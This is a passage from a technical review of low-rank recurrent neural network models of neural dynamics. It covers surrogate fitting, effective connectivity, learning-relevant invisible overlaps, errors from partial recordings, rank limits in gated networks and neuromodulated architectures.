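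Jamkhandi and colleagues tested JEDI on a chaotic network of 200 neurons with rank-five connectivity and several kinds of input, including oscillations, ramps and steps. They averaged the lists for one kind of input and used the average to predict new trials. The low-rank version predicted these trials much better than a version that generated full-rank matrices. The average list for a sine input also worked for a cosine input.

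For a network trained on a memory task, JEDI recovered a central fixed point and an approximate ring of fixed points, similar to those of the original. In recordings from monkey motor cortex, the lists for eight reach directions formed a ring. The generated networks were closer to the boundary between stability and chaos during movement than during preparation. At the end of a reach, the neural activity approached different stable fixed points for different directions.

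These weights need careful interpretation because JEDI's recurrent networks receive no external input, so any effect of an input has to appear as a change in their recurrent weights. In one test, Jamkhandi and colleagues drove a network with sine waves of 1 to 10 Hz. The eigenvalues of the matrices JEDI generated matched the activity, indicating faster rotation at higher frequencies, but the frequency came from the input, and the driven network's recurrent weights never changed. The monkey results are ambiguous in the same way, since other areas may send different inputs to motor cortex during preparation and movement. Jamkhandi and colleagues also warn that recording only part of a circuit can lead researchers to infer the wrong mechanism.

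### Reduced models without neurons

Some methods describe a network's activity without modeling connections between neurons. In *Data-driven reduced modeling of neural dynamics*, Marraffa, Krause and colleagues (2026) start at a fixed point and look for a curve or surface that the activity approaches and then stays on. They fit its shape and the flow along it with polynomials. For a network of 100 neurons trained on the context-dependent task, a single variable and a degree-five polynomial were enough to predict activity during a decision with an average error of about 3%.

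In their analysis, activity without sensory input drifts slowly along a curve toward a stable fixed point, rather than staying where it is as it would on a line attractor. With sensory input, an unstable fixed point separates two stable ones, which correspond to the choices. As the relevant signal changes sign, fixed points appear and disappear near the starting state, so activity that starts there flows to the correct choice.

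A rank-one surrogate with constant inputs also has a one-dimensional flow, so the two methods can describe the dynamics equally simply. Marraffa and colleagues' curve has the advantage of lying in the original network's state space and passing through its fixed points. But the polynomial's coefficients do not correspond to particular neurons. To learn what silencing a group of neurons would do, one would have to silence them in the original network and fit a new polynomial, whereas a low-rank surrogate can predict the effect beforehand.

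### Does a surrogate explain its target?

A surrogate's equations explain the original network only if both networks work in the same way. In a study by Pagan and colleagues, most full-rank networks relied mainly on selection-vector modulation, which rank-one networks cannot show in terms of firing rates. Fitting a rank-one surrogate to such a network would therefore always lead to the mistaken conclusion that the network relies on input modulation, even if the surrogate fit its activity closely.

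Pagan and colleagues raise a similar concern about the "latent circuit" of Christopher Langdon and Tatiana Engel, a surrogate with eight units. Two stand for the choices, two for each sensory feature and two for the contexts. The fitted circuit suppressed irrelevant signals before they reached the choice units, but each input and output could connect only to its designated units. Pagan and colleagues consider it unclear whether the result would be the same without these constraints.

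LINT's rule for choosing the rank does not fully remove the problem. The rule raises the rank only while the fit improves noticeably, but the activity that distinguishes two mechanisms may be brief and contribute little to the total variance. In Krause and colleagues' networks, directions with little variance still mattered for performance.

The silencing test partly answers the objection. Fitting the surrogate revealed groups of neurons that were not apparent in the original network's input weights, and those groups had the predicted roles in the original. This would be unlikely if the surrogate had captured nothing of the original's organization. However, a network that uses selection-vector modulation might also depend on particular neurons in only one context. The test therefore supports the division into populations more strongly than the claim that selection happens through input modulation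 alone.

In an artificial network, researchers can settle this directly by comparing the original network's dynamical selection vector between contexts. If the vector changes direction, a rank-one surrogate has the wrong mechanism, and they can try a higher rank or include responses to brief pulses and silencing in the fitted data. The question is still open for brains. Pagan and colleagues note that rank-one networks are consistent with their recordings from rats, because they have not yet measured how much the animals rely on selection-vector modulation.

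## What activity leaves undetermined about connectivity

A surrogate whose rank is too low can reproduce a network's activity through the wrong mechanism. Raising the rank does not fully solve this problem, because many connectivity matrices of the same rank produce the same activity. Some of the differences between these matrices are harmless, but others affect how a network learns or how it behaves outside the recorded trials.

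### Rescaling and the choice of axes

Doubling every entry of m and halving every entry of n leaves J = (1/N)mnᵀ unchanged, so every neuron behaves as before and only the latent variable κ changes. In the three-neuron example with m = (1, 2, 2) and n = (9, 0, 12), the stable fixed points move from κ = ±7 to κ = ±3.5, because the activity κm has to stay the same.

At rank R, one can also replace the output vectors with R independent combinations of them, as long as the selection vectors change to compensate. This can alter the apparent mechanism. One of the earlier rank-two examples had an overlap matrix with rows (0.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 0.5), and was bistable because its two latent variables excited each other. With κ₁ + κ₂ and κ₁ − κ₂ as the latent variables, the same network has self-couplings of 2 and −1 and no interaction between the variables. The eigenvalues of the overlap matrix and the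 number and stability of the fixed points are the same in both descriptions, but a diagram of which latent variable excites which depends on the choice of axes.

Valente and colleagues remove most of this ambiguity by adopting the singular value decomposition of J as a convention, with the left singular vectors as output vectors and suitably scaled right singular vectors as selection vectors.

### Effective connectivity

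Other changes alter J itself but leave the activity unchanged. The selection vector n acts only through the sum (1/N) nᵀφ(x), so adding a vector to n has no effect if that vector is perpendicular to every pattern of firing rates that occurs. In a linear network that starts at rest, these patterns are combinations of the output and input vectors, so only n's overlaps with those vectors matter. A rank-one network for the context-dependent decision task has four input vectors, two for the signals and two for the cues. If such a network had 512 neurons and were linear, n would affect the activity only through five overlaps, and the other 507 dimensions of n could change without affecting it.

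Valente and colleagues define the effective connectivity by removing this free part. They project each selection vector onto the span of all output and input vectors, which gives

J_eff = (1/N) Σᵣ m⁽ʳ⁾ n_eff⁽ʳ⁾ᵀ.

They used this matrix to check whether LINT had recovered the connectivity of low-rank networks with known weights. The table shows how well the fitted networks matched the originals.

| Task | Correlation of raw weights | Correlation of effective connectivity | R² of the activity | Rank |
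|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision making | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 1 |
| Context-dependent decision | 0.57 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 1 |
| Working memory | 0.43 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 2 |
| Delayed match-to-sample | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.98 | 2 |

If the loadings have means near zero, the correlation between two rank-one matrices is the correlation between their output vectors times the correlation between their selection vectors. An effective correlation of 0.99 therefore requires the two networks to have almost identical output vectors, so nearly all of the disagreement between their raw weights comes from their selection vectors, n.

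A likely reason is that gradient descent changes n only by adding patterns of firing rates that occur during training, so the free part of n largely stays at its random starting value. Two networks that start from different random values would then agree in the effective part of n and differ in the rest. A single weight Jᵢⱼ from a fitted network therefore poorly predicts the strength of an actual synapse, even when the network fits the activity almost perfectly.

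### When the removed part matters

When the transfer function is linear, n influences the dynamics only through its projections on the output and input vectors. Valente and colleagues state this too, but their networks use tanh, and tanh(κm) is generally not a multiple of m, so other parts of n can also affect the dynamics. In the three-neuron example, removing the part of n perpendicular to m changes n from (9, 0, 12) to about (3.67, 7.33, 7.33). The overlap is still 11 and the flow near zero is the same, but the stable fixed points move from ±7 to about ±6.1.

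If the loadings come from a single zero-mean Gaussian distribution, the claim becomes accurate again in a large network, because n affects the dynamics only through its overlaps and a common gain. With several populations, n's overlaps within each population matter separately.

A projection that ignores the populations can destroy the computation. The earlier rank-one network with two populations had three stable states, at κ = 0 and κ = ±7.13. The overlap between its n and m is −2.75 and m has unit variance, so the projection replaces n with −2.75m in every neuron. All feedback is then negative, and the network always decays to zero.

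A similar problem arises in the two-population network for context-dependent decisions. Its selectivity depends on n covarying with one signal's input vector in the first population and with the other's in the second. If both input vectors have unit variance in both populations, projecting n onto their span spreads both covariances evenly over all neurons, so both signals count equally in both contexts. The projection removes the part of n that makes the network select a signal, even though the definition treats that part as irrelevant.

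The effective correlation of 0.99 for the context-dependent task therefore shows that the original and fitted networks have similar output vectors and similar overall overlaps, but it does not establish that they share the same populations. The task performance of the fitted networks and, for full-rank originals, the silencing experiments are better evidence for that. One could also define the effective part of n separately for each population, or project n onto the firing-rate patterns that occur during the task, which preserves the activity on those trials exactly.

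The value of 0.63 for delayed match-to-sample is harder to explain. Valente and colleagues describe the overall agreement as very high and give no reason for this exception in presenting the results. The activity in this task had the highest R² of all four, so a poor fit is not the cause. The working-memory network also had rank two and reached 0.93, and the context-dependent task also needs two populations, so neither property alone explains the low value. The cause may be their combination, which only match-to-sample has among the four tasks. Match-to-sample may also constrain the weights less, because its few combinations of sample and test stimuli drive the network through fewer states than continuously varying signals do. Nobody has established which of these explanations is right.

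### Overlaps that only learning reveals

Weights that do not affect a network's current function can still affect how it learns. Ger and Barak worked this out for a linear rank-one network with one input vector I and one readout vector w. Four overlaps determine its output: s, between n and m; q, between n and I; p₁, between w and I; and p₂, between w and m. Ger and Barak call these loss-visible, because the loss depends on them alone. In response to a brief pulse, the output is

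(p₁ − p₂q/s) e⁻ᵗ + (p₂q/s) e^(−(1−s)t).

The overlaps p₂ and q appear only as a product, which reflects the freedom to rescale m against n.

Now let gradient descent change all four vectors in small steps, and write L_s for the derivative of the loss with respect to s, and so on. The selection vector changes in proportion to L_q I + L_s m, and the output vector in proportion to L_p₂ w + L_s n. Their overlap therefore follows

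ds/dτ = −(1/N) [(⟨m²⟩ + ⟨n²⟩) L_s + ⟨mI⟩ L_q + ⟨nw⟩ L_p₂],

where τ is learning time. The quantities that multiply the derivatives have no influence on the output. Across all four equations there are six of them: the overlaps ⟨mI⟩ and ⟨nw⟩ and the mean squares of the four vectors. Ger and Barak call them loss-invisible.

With σ for the list of the four visible overlaps, the equations become

dσ/dτ = −G ∇L, with G = DDᵀ.

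The matrix D contains the derivatives of the four overlaps with respect to all 4N weights, and G is its Gram matrix, which holds the scalar products of D's rows. Multiplied by N, the entries of G are:

| | p₁ | p₂ | q | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p₁ | ⟨w²⟩ + ⟨I²⟩ | ⟨mI⟩ | ⟨nw⟩ | 0 |
| p₂ | ⟨mI⟩ | ⟨w²⟩ + ⟨m²⟩ | 0 | ⟨nw⟩ |
| q | ⟨nw⟩ | 0 | ⟨n²⟩ + ⟨I²⟩ | ⟨mI⟩ |
| s | 0 | ⟨nw⟩ | ⟨mI⟩ | ⟨n²⟩ + ⟨m²⟩ |

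The visible overlaps determine the gradient, and the invisible ones determine how strongly each overlap responds to it. The invisible overlaps also change during learning, and the ten quantities together obey a closed system of equations. For this linear network, the system predicts learning exactly in the limit of small steps.

If the four vectors are independent and have unit variance, G is 2/N times the identity matrix. Adding to n a vector of variance 3 that is perpendicular to m, I and w leaves the output unchanged, but it raises ⟨n²⟩ from 1 to 4 and makes s and q respond 2.5 times as strongly to the same gradient. Effective connectivity leaves out this added vector, so a network reduced to its effective connectivity can learn at a different speed from the original.

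Ger and Barak demonstrated the effect with two networks that had the same visible overlaps but different invisible ones. Their outputs were identical, even when noise disturbed the input. The researchers then trained both networks to act as an exponential filter, which responds to a pulse with e^(−ct) for a given decay rate c. The outputs diverged, and only one network's loss stayed on a plateau for a while. The ten equations predicted both learning curves.

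Before training, the two networks have the same latent variables and outputs, but their individual neurons may differ in activity. Neuron j has activation κmⱼ + ũIⱼ, so a larger ⟨m²⟩ makes the recorded activity larger. The networks in this demonstration differed in ⟨m²⟩ and ⟨mI⟩, among other quantities, so a recording of all their neurons could have distinguished them. A difference in ⟨n²⟩ alone would not appear in such a recording until learning began.

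### Can invisible overlaps store a training history?

Ger and Barak next trained a linear network of 500 neurons on task A, then on task B, then on A again. Both tasks were exponential filters, with decay rates of 0.2 for A and 0.4 for B, so s had to move from 0.8 to 0.6 and back. When the network returned to task A, the invisible overlaps also returned to their earlier values, although the task did not require this.

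The reason is a conservation law. Gradient descent changes w and n by adding multiples of I and m, and changes I and m by adding multiples of w and n. As a result, the matrix

K = wwᵀ + nnᵀ − mmᵀ − IIᵀ

stays constant in the limit of small steps. For example, ⟨w²⟩ + ⟨n²⟩ − ⟨m²⟩ − ⟨I²⟩ can never change. Together with the symmetry of the filter task, this leaves the invisible overlaps no freedom to settle elsewhere, and the network keeps no trace of having learned task B.

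Label noise breaks the conservation law. When Ger and Barak added random noise to the target output, K drifted and invisible quantities such as ⟨m²⟩ fell, while the network still performed task A. Most visible overlaps barely changed, but p₂ and q moved toward each other because the task fixes only their product. The Adam optimizer also breaks the law. Even without noise, the invisible overlaps settled at new values after training returned to task A, so they depended on the training history.

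In a nonlinear network with Gaussian loadings, the three quantities that affect the gain, ⟨m²⟩, ⟨I²⟩ and ⟨mI⟩, become visible, and only ⟨n²⟩, ⟨w²⟩ and ⟨nw⟩ remain invisible. K is no longer conserved, so these last three can store a training history without any label noise. Ger and Barak tested this with ten pairs of networks. The two networks in each pair started identical, learned either a flip-flop or an integration task, and then learned to imitate the same third network. With a little noise added to the overlaps, a classifier could still infer the first task from the three invisible ones, but performed at chance with the seven visible ones.

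These 20 networks existed only as solutions of the ten equations. This guarantees Gaussian loadings, which full training may not preserve. The number of overlaps also grows quickly with rank. A linear rank-two network with one input and one readout already has 9 visible and 12 invisible overlaps.

Ger and Barak propose probing an animal's circuits by watching how it learns, but this approach depends on how synapses change. Their theory assumes gradient descent on m and n separately, so rescaling m against n alters learning even though it leaves J unchanged. They acknowledge that the theory does not yet cover the many studies that train J directly or add random full-rank connections. A surrogate fitted to activity may reproduce a circuit's present behavior well and still wrongly predict how that circuit will learn.

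### Recording only some of the neurons

Recording only a small part of a circuit can introduce systematic errors into a fitted model. In *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics*, Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2024) simulated two circuits that integrate an input over time. One was a line attractor and the other a feedforward chain, in which each pattern of activity excites later ones and none sustains itself. All eigenvalues of the chain's connectivity are zero, and its memory lasts only about as long as a signal takes to pass through it.

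Linear models with five latent variables, each fitted to 5% of the neurons in one circuit, matched the recorded activity very well. Both models contained a line attractor, but the one in the chain's model was an artifact of the fit. In each model, the slowest time constant was more than 64 times the next one, whereas earlier work had taken a ratio of two as a sign of an approximate line attractor.

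A formula derived by Qian and colleagues shows how the error arises. For a linear network driven by noise, with unlimited data and no penalty on large weights, the fitted connectivity is

Ĵ = P J C Pᵀ (P C Pᵀ)⁻¹,

where C is the covariance matrix of the activity and P selects the observed neurons. This amounts to a regression of each neuron's recurrent input on the observed activity. If part of that input comes from unobserved neurons, the regression attributes it to observed neurons whose activity is correlated with it.

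Suppose the first neuron in a chain of two excites the second with weight 1, both have independent noise of equal strength, and we record only the second. The formula then gives the second neuron a self-connection of 1/3, although it has none. The error is larger when we record only the last neuron of a longer chain. The apparent self-connection is 0.91 with 100 neurons and 0.97 with 1,000, which implies time constants of 11 and 36.

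Symmetric connectivity does not cause this problem. Qian and colleagues prove that the fitted eigenvalues then stay within the range of the true ones, and they recovered an approximate line attractor from 5% of its neurons. Low-rank networks are generally not symmetric, because m and n differ. If m and n are perpendicular, activity along n drives activity along m but nothing feeds back, as in a two-step chain. Let g be the only non-zero singular value of J and f the observed fraction of neurons. For a large network with random loadings, the formula then gives the fitted model a false eigenvalue of

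f(1 − f)g² / (2 + fg² − f²g²/2).

With 5% of the neurons observed, this is 0.02 for g = 1 and 0.69 for g = 10. It disappears when all neurons are observed. In nonlinear low-rank networks, Qian and colleagues found that overestimated eigenvalues can also add stable fixed points and limit cycles.

In Valente and colleagues' subsampling test, rank-one surrogates still reproduced the recorded activity when they used only 1% of a network's neurons. But Qian and colleagues' fits to the chain were also excellent, so a good fit to a small sample does not show that the surrogate's fixed points exist in the full circuit. Qian and colleagues consider directly perturbing activity the most important way to check a proposed attractor.

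A small sample also causes random errors. *Latent computing by biological neural networks* (2025) finds that even when the experimenter knows the exact loadings in m and n of every observed neuron, the reconstructed latent dynamics can vary widely if the sample is very sparse. For example, in a network of 1,000 neurons where n is 1.05m plus independent noise of unit variance and the actual overlap is 1.05, estimates from random samples of 50 neurons have a standard deviation of about 0.25. Roughly two in five would therefore fall below 1 and wrongly imply that the network has no memory.

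### Different networks for the same task

A task leaves even more undetermined than one network's activity does, because separately trained networks can solve it with different dynamics. Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021), in *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks*, trained networks with identical settings on several tasks and obtained qualitatively different solutions. The networks produced the same output on the trained stimuli, but their reduced dynamics fell into a handful of classes. Activity in response to those stimuli only partly predicted a network's class.

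Huang, Singh and colleagues (2025) call this variety solution degeneracy. In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, they measure it separately in behavior, neural dynamics and weights, using 3,400 networks trained on four tasks, including the flip-flop memory. They point out that networks with similar performance can have strikingly different internal solutions, while earlier studies often analyzed individual trained networks. A mechanism found in one low-rank surrogate therefore describes, at best, the network that produced the data. One would have to fit many independently trained networks to claim that the task requires this mechanism.

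Training many networks may still miss some solutions, because standard training favors others. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) trained networks one after another and penalized each new one if the activity of its predecessors could linearly predict its own. The resulting networks tended to store information in activity patterns that changed over time, and did not use fixed points or regions of slow flow. Some performed better than the standard solutions under difficult, unfamiliar conditions. Fixed points found in every conventionally trained network may therefore reflect the training method as much as the task.

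Limiting the rank further narrows the set of connectivity matrices that can fit the activity. Jamkhandi and colleagues constrain the rank in JEDI because many matrices can reproduce the same activity. In their test with sine-wave inputs, the eigenvalues of the low-rank matrices followed the input frequency, while those of a full-rank version did not. The constraint makes fits more consistent by excluding alternatives that the data may not rule out. If the recorded circuit's connectivity is one of those alternatives, repeated low-rank fits can agree with each other and still be wrong.

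## Harder tasks, higher ranks and gated architectures

Most of the standard tasks require a network to remember only one or two quantities, so results on them may not carry over to harder tasks. Harder tasks might require a higher rank, or gradient descent might fail to find a low-rank solution even when one exists. A network might also train well, but at a rank too high for anyone to understand its latent dynamics.

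### Rank, memory and precision

In the K-back task, a network receives a series of pulses of −1 or 1 and reports the K-th last, so raising K by one adds one bit to the memory load. Valente and colleagues fitted low-rank surrogates to full-rank networks trained on this task. The fitted rank grew only linearly with K, although the number of possible memory contents doubles with each added bit. Linear growth would be expected if each remembered pulse took up a roughly fixed number of latent variables.

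The minimum rank of K that they expected is not a strict limit. In principle, one latent variable can hold all the bits if each pulse b = ±1 moves it two-thirds of the way to b and it stays constant between pulses. Starting from zero, two positive pulses take it to 8/9, a negative then a positive pulse to 4/9, a positive then a negative pulse to −4/9, and two negative pulses to −8/9. The latest pulse determines the sign, and earlier pulses have progressively smaller effects on the value. A rank-one network with enough populations can approximate this flow, and a readout of many neurons can approximate the function that recovers the K-th last pulse.

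The drawback is that the readout must resolve gaps as narrow as 2/3ᴷ, or about 0.00003 for K = 10, in a variable that ranges from −1 to 1. A little noise would destroy the older memories. A higher rank avoids this by giving each bit its own latent variable. The rank a network needs therefore depends on how much noise it has to tolerate as well as how much it has to remember.

*High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* studies networks that had to locate rewards in one- and two-dimensional spaces by integrating a continuously varying speed. Low-rank connectivity accounted for the low-dimensional activity that encoded location. But the networks needed high-rank connectivity to perform accurately and to generalize to unfamiliar speeds. The high-rank connectivity corrected errors in the location estimate through signals spread across the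 network. Integration is especially vulnerable to such errors because they accumulate.

### Networks that jump at random

Generating random behavior is difficult in a different way. Torre and colleagues trained networks to turn Gaussian noise into the output of hidden Markov models. The simplest model had two hidden states and a 5% chance of switching at each step, so it stayed in each state for 20 steps on average. One state emitted output 1 and the other output 3, each with 99% probability. The other models were chains of three to five states, a loop of four states, and three states with jumps between every pair.

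No single output sequence was correct, so the loss compared batches of sequences from the network and the Markov model and measured how much their distributions differed. Torre and colleagues trained 150 networks and mainly analyzed those with 150 neurons and 100 noise inputs.

One might expect a stable fixed point for each hidden state, with noise pushing the network from one to another. Instead, without noise, all activity converged to a single fixed point. Noise pushed it outward onto a closed orbit with slow regions, in which one output dominated, and fast passages between them. In the two-state network, a jump happens as follows:

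1. While the activity is in a slow region, two groups of three "kick neurons" are below their firing thresholds and silent.
2. Two larger groups, comprising about 70 neurons, accumulate noise. Each excites itself and one triplet of kick neurons, and inhibits the other group and the other triplet.
3. The activity drifts into a zone where one triplet is close to threshold, so a small additional input can activate it.
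4. The active triplet excites itself and inhibits the other, and the activity moves almost deterministically to the other slow region.

Silencing the kick neurons trapped the network's activity in its current region, and so did removing the noise they received through the larger groups. Removing the noise to other neurons in the same way left the switching intact. Doubling the kick neurons' activity made the network overshoot its target.

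A more complicated set of hidden states did not always require a new mechanism. For longer chains, the networks changed the angle between the readout vectors and the plane of the orbit instead of adding slow regions, which made the output probabilities vary more gradually. For the loop and the fully connected model, the networks combined several orbits of the same kind.

These orbits produce nearly periodic switching, whereas in a Markov model the chance of leaving a state does not depend on how long the system has been there. The networks closely matched the target models in output frequencies, step-to-step transitions and the overall distance between sequences. Torre and colleagues did not directly compare how long the networks and the target models stayed in each state, which would be a stricter test.

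They also did not limit or measure the rank, so these results do not show what rank the task requires. The dynamics might fit into a few latent variables, because much of the description concerns orbits in a plane. But a population average would describe the mechanism poorly, because six of the 150 neurons trigger every jump. The exact latent equations could still describe it if they included the noise each neuron receives, which determines when a kick neuron crosses its threshold.

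### Limiting the rank during training

If a modeler writes J as a product of two thin matrices and trains those, gradient descent behaves differently from when it trains J directly. Consider one component whose singular value s is the product of two lengths, a and b. When J is trained directly, s changes in proportion to the derivative of the loss with respect to s. When the factors are trained,

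ds/dτ = −(a² + b²) ∂L/∂s,

and if a and b are equal, the right-hand side becomes −2s ∂L/∂s. A component that is ten times smaller therefore grows ten times more slowly under the same gradient, so the largest components tend to solve the task before the others have grown much.

*Divisive Normalization Shapes Low-Rank Slow Manifolds for Continuous Working Memory* (2026) reports a compression of this kind. Its networks have 128 neurons and use divisive normalization, in which each neuron's response is divided by the combined activity of other neurons. When the rank was limited to 8, 16, 24 or 32, training produced matrices with a significantly lower effective rank, a measure of how many singular values are substantial, than in networks without a limit. According to the paper, this suggests that the tasks need few dimensions, but the extra compression also comes from training the two factors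 of each matrix together.

Limiting the rank can also prevent a network from learning at all. Miceli Barone (2016), in *Low-Rank Passthrough Neural Networks*, tested this in gated recurrent units, or GRUs, which are simpler relatives of the LSTM. At each step, every unit keeps a fraction fᵢ of its previous state and replaces the rest with a new proposal:

xᵢ(t) = fᵢ xᵢ(t−1) + (1 − fᵢ) × proposalᵢ.

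The fraction fᵢ, called a gate, depends on the current input and on the previous state of the whole network. A GRU has three recurrent matrices, two for its gates and one for the proposal, and Miceli Barone factorized all three.

In the hardest version of the copy task, the network received ten symbols from an alphabet of eight, waited about 500 steps, and had to reproduce them in order. A full-rank GRU with 128 units learned this with nearly 50,000 recurrent parameters. A purely low-rank GRU did not converge unless it had more parameters than the full-rank one, which for 128 units means a rank of 64 or more. With a trainable diagonal added to each low-rank matrix, a rank-50 GRU with 39,168 recurrent parameters reached almost perfect accuracy in fewer than 35,000 updates.

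A purely low-rank GRU of rank 24 learned to add two marked numbers in a sequence of 750, so the long delay alone does not explain the failure on the copy task. Adding requires the network to keep a running sum, while copying requires it to keep ten separate symbols in order. On a third task, classifying handwritten digits from their pixels in a fixed scrambled order, the diagonal helped but was not essential.

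| Type of GRU | Units | Rank | Parameters | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-rank | 128 | Unrestricted | 51,000 | 92.8% |
| Low-rank | 128 | 24 | 20,200 | 91.8% |
| Low-rank | 512 | 4 | 19,500 | 91.3% |
| Low-rank plus diagonal | 128 | 24 | 20,600 | 93.5% |
| Low-rank plus diagonal | 256 | 24 | 41,200 | 94.7% |

### Why a diagonal helps, and what it costs

A diagonal entry connects a unit to itself, which Miceli Barone suggests lets the unit's own state directly control how much of the input enters it. In a purely low-rank GRU, the recurrent part of every gate depends on the same few weighted sums of the network's state. This makes it harder to write one symbol into some units while protecting the symbols stored in others.

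The effect on memory is easier to calculate in the rate equation. Let the connectivity be a diagonal matrix with entries dᵢ plus a low-rank part. If the neurons are linear, the activity of neuron i decays with its own time constant, 1/(1 − dᵢ). With tanh and dᵢ = 2, each neuron becomes the self-exciting neuron from the beginning of this account, which can store one bit by itself. Storing one of the copy task's 8¹⁰ = 2³⁰ possible sequences takes 30 bits, so thirty such neurons could hold a whole sequence. The low-rank part would only have to coordinate writing and reading.

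But those thirty neurons are now thirty separate variables. Even in a linear network, the reduction stays the same only if all the dᵢ are equal, in which case the diagonal just slows the leak. If the dᵢ take L different values, each group of neurons that shares a value filters the recurrent and external signals differently, so the number of latent variables and filtered inputs is multiplied by L. For example, a network with a low-rank part of rank two, three inputs and five values of dᵢ has ten latent variables and fifteen filtered inputs. If every neuron has its own value, the reduced description is no simpler than the original. With tanh, even equal dᵢ move the activity out of the span of the output and input vectors, because tanh(κmᵢ) is not proportional to mᵢ.

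Gates cause a similar problem without any added diagonal. In continuous time, and leaving out the GRU's second gate, the state rᵢ of each unit follows

drᵢ/dt = gᵢ [−rᵢ + φ(Σᵣ mᵢ⁽ʳ⁾κᵣ + inputs)], with κᵣ = (1/N) Σᵢ nᵢ⁽ʳ⁾rᵢ,

where gᵢ is the speed at which the gate lets the unit change. If all units share one gate g, multiplying by n⁽ʳ⁾ and averaging gives

dκᵣ/dt = g [−κᵣ + (1/N) Σᵢ nᵢ⁽ʳ⁾φ(Σₗ mᵢ⁽ˡ⁾κₗ + inputs)].

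This is the usual latent equation with an adjustable speed. If the gates differ between units, the leak contributes (1/N) Σᵢ nᵢ⁽ʳ⁾gᵢrᵢ, which cannot be calculated from κ. One could treat this sum as another latent variable, but its equation contains another weighted sum, and so on. The dynamics of a gated network therefore may not reduce to equations for a few latent variables, even if its recurrent matrices have very low rank.

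### Gating whole components

The reduction survives if the gates act on the low-rank components instead of on individual neurons. Costacurta, Bhandarkar and colleagues (2024), in *Structured flexibility in recurrent neural networks via neuromodulation*, built such a network. Their inspiration was neuromodulators such as dopamine, chemicals that change the strength of connections in the brain. A small, slow network without a rank limit produces a signal hᵣ(t) between 0 and 1 for each component of a larger low-rank network, whose connectivity becomes

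J(t) = (1/N) Σᵣ hᵣ(t) m⁽ʳ⁾n⁽ʳ⁾ᵀ.

The recurrent input still points along the output vectors, so the latent equations are

dκᵣ/dt = −κᵣ + hᵣ(t) (1/N) Σⱼ nⱼ⁽ʳ⁾φ(xⱼ).

If the neurons are linear and each latent variable drives only itself with an overlap of one, this becomes dκᵣ/dt = −(1 − hᵣ)κᵣ. The signal then sets how quickly a memory fades, from a time constant of 1 when hᵣ = 0 to no fading when hᵣ = 1. The forget gate of an LSTM does the same. Costacurta and colleagues also prove that, under suitable assumptions, an LSTM can reproduce the dynamics of such a modulated network.

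They first tested it on timing. The network had to measure the interval between two cues and, after a third cue, produce a ramp of the same duration. For a linear rank-one network, the required modulation can be calculated. If f(t) is the target output, d the constant offset of the readout and s the overlap of m and n, then approximately

s h(t) = 1 + f′(t)/(f(t) − d).

For a ramp from 0 to 1 with d = −1, the right-hand side falls from 1.10 to 1.05 if the ramp lasts 10 time constants, and from 1.05 to 1.025 if it lasts 20. The modulation in trained rank-one networks closely followed the formula, even for intervals not used in training.

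At rank three, Costacurta and colleagues compared modulated networks with ordinary low-rank networks that had about the same number of parameters. Over ten runs of each, the modulated networks consistently had lower error on trained and new intervals. Holding one of the three modulation signals constant stopped the network from adjusting the slope of the ramp. However, the ordinary networks received only the cues, and previous work had shown that low-rank networks generalize better on this task if they also receive a constant input that depends on the interval. Modulation is therefore one way to provide this flexibility, but it may not be the only way.

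Costacurta and colleagues next used four tasks, in which the network reported an angle or its opposite, either while the angle was visible or from memory. They trained on three tasks, froze the low-rank network and retrained only the small network on the fourth, reporting the opposite angle from memory. The modulated network learned the fourth task more consistently than an ordinary low-rank network whose input weights were retrained, although fewer of its parameters could change. The frozen components already supported memory and reversal, and the small network only had to combine them differently.

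If networks trained on many tasks also reuse components in this way, the rank they need could grow more slowly than the number of tasks. Costacurta and colleagues cite a study by Laura Driscoll and others in which a network trained on a range of tasks shared patterns of dynamics between them. But finding shared dynamics in a network's activity does not measure its rank, and four closely related tasks about one angle are weak evidence for larger collections.

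In the hardest test, the network received a position and then a list of 25 integers, and had to report the integer at that position. Here the low-rank network also sent feedback to the small network. Modulated networks and LSTMs succeeded, whereas ordinary low-rank and full-rank networks with the same number of parameters largely failed. Gating therefore enabled networks to solve the task, while a higher rank alone did not. In one modulated network, activity in the small network settled at a point on an approximate line attractor that encoded the position. When the requested integer arrived, the modulation switched, and the low-rank network moved to a point on another line that encoded the integer's value.

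The larger part of that network had 18 neurons and rank eight, and the smaller part had five neurons. Reducing the network's 23 neurons to thirteen variables does not simplify it much. The largest networks in the study had about 100 neurons, and Costacurta and colleagues did not compare any of them with brain recordings.

### How many couplings can one understand?

The effective-circuit equation becomes harder to interpret long before it becomes hard to compute. Each of P populations contributes a covariance for every pair of latent variables and for every combination of an input and a latent variable. With K inputs and zero-mean loadings, this makes

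P(R² + RK)

contributions to the effective couplings. For two latent variables, four inputs and two populations, the number is 24, which fits in a small diagram. For ten latent variables, ten inputs and five populations, it is 1,000, and each contribution changes with its population's gain. The flow field has ten dimensions and can no longer be drawn, and a complete search for fixed points is impractical in most cases.

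Many of these couplings could be unnecessary. If ten latent variables form five pairs that do not interact with each other, only 20 of the 100 recurrent couplings remain per population, and one can draw each pair's flow field separately. But a poor choice of axes can hide these pairs. Using singular vectors as the axes does not solve this, because perpendicular output vectors do not make the latent variables independent.

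Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Factorized Low-Rank RNN Framework for Uncovering Independent Neural Latent Dynamics*, introduce FacRNN, a method that looks for groups of latent variables when fitting a low-rank network to recordings. It treats the network as a variational autoencoder, a model that compresses data into a few variables and then reconstructs the data from them. The selection vectors compress the data, and the output vectors reconstruct it. The loss includes a penalty that measures how far the joint distribution of all latent variables is from the product of the groups' separate distributions. This penalty is zero if the groups are statistically independent, and it allows any dependence between variables within a group.

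FacRNN was tested on simulated recordings of 20 neurons driven by two independent chaotic systems with three variables each. The measure of dependence between groups of latent variables was about 0.13 for FacRNN, close to the true value of about 0.1, and about 0.86 for an ordinary low-rank network. All the methods reconstructed the activity about equally well and found similar overall connectivity, but they divided that connectivity into parts differently, and FacRNN's parts matched the true ones best. Fitting an ordinary low-rank network and then separating its latent variables worked less well than FacRNN.

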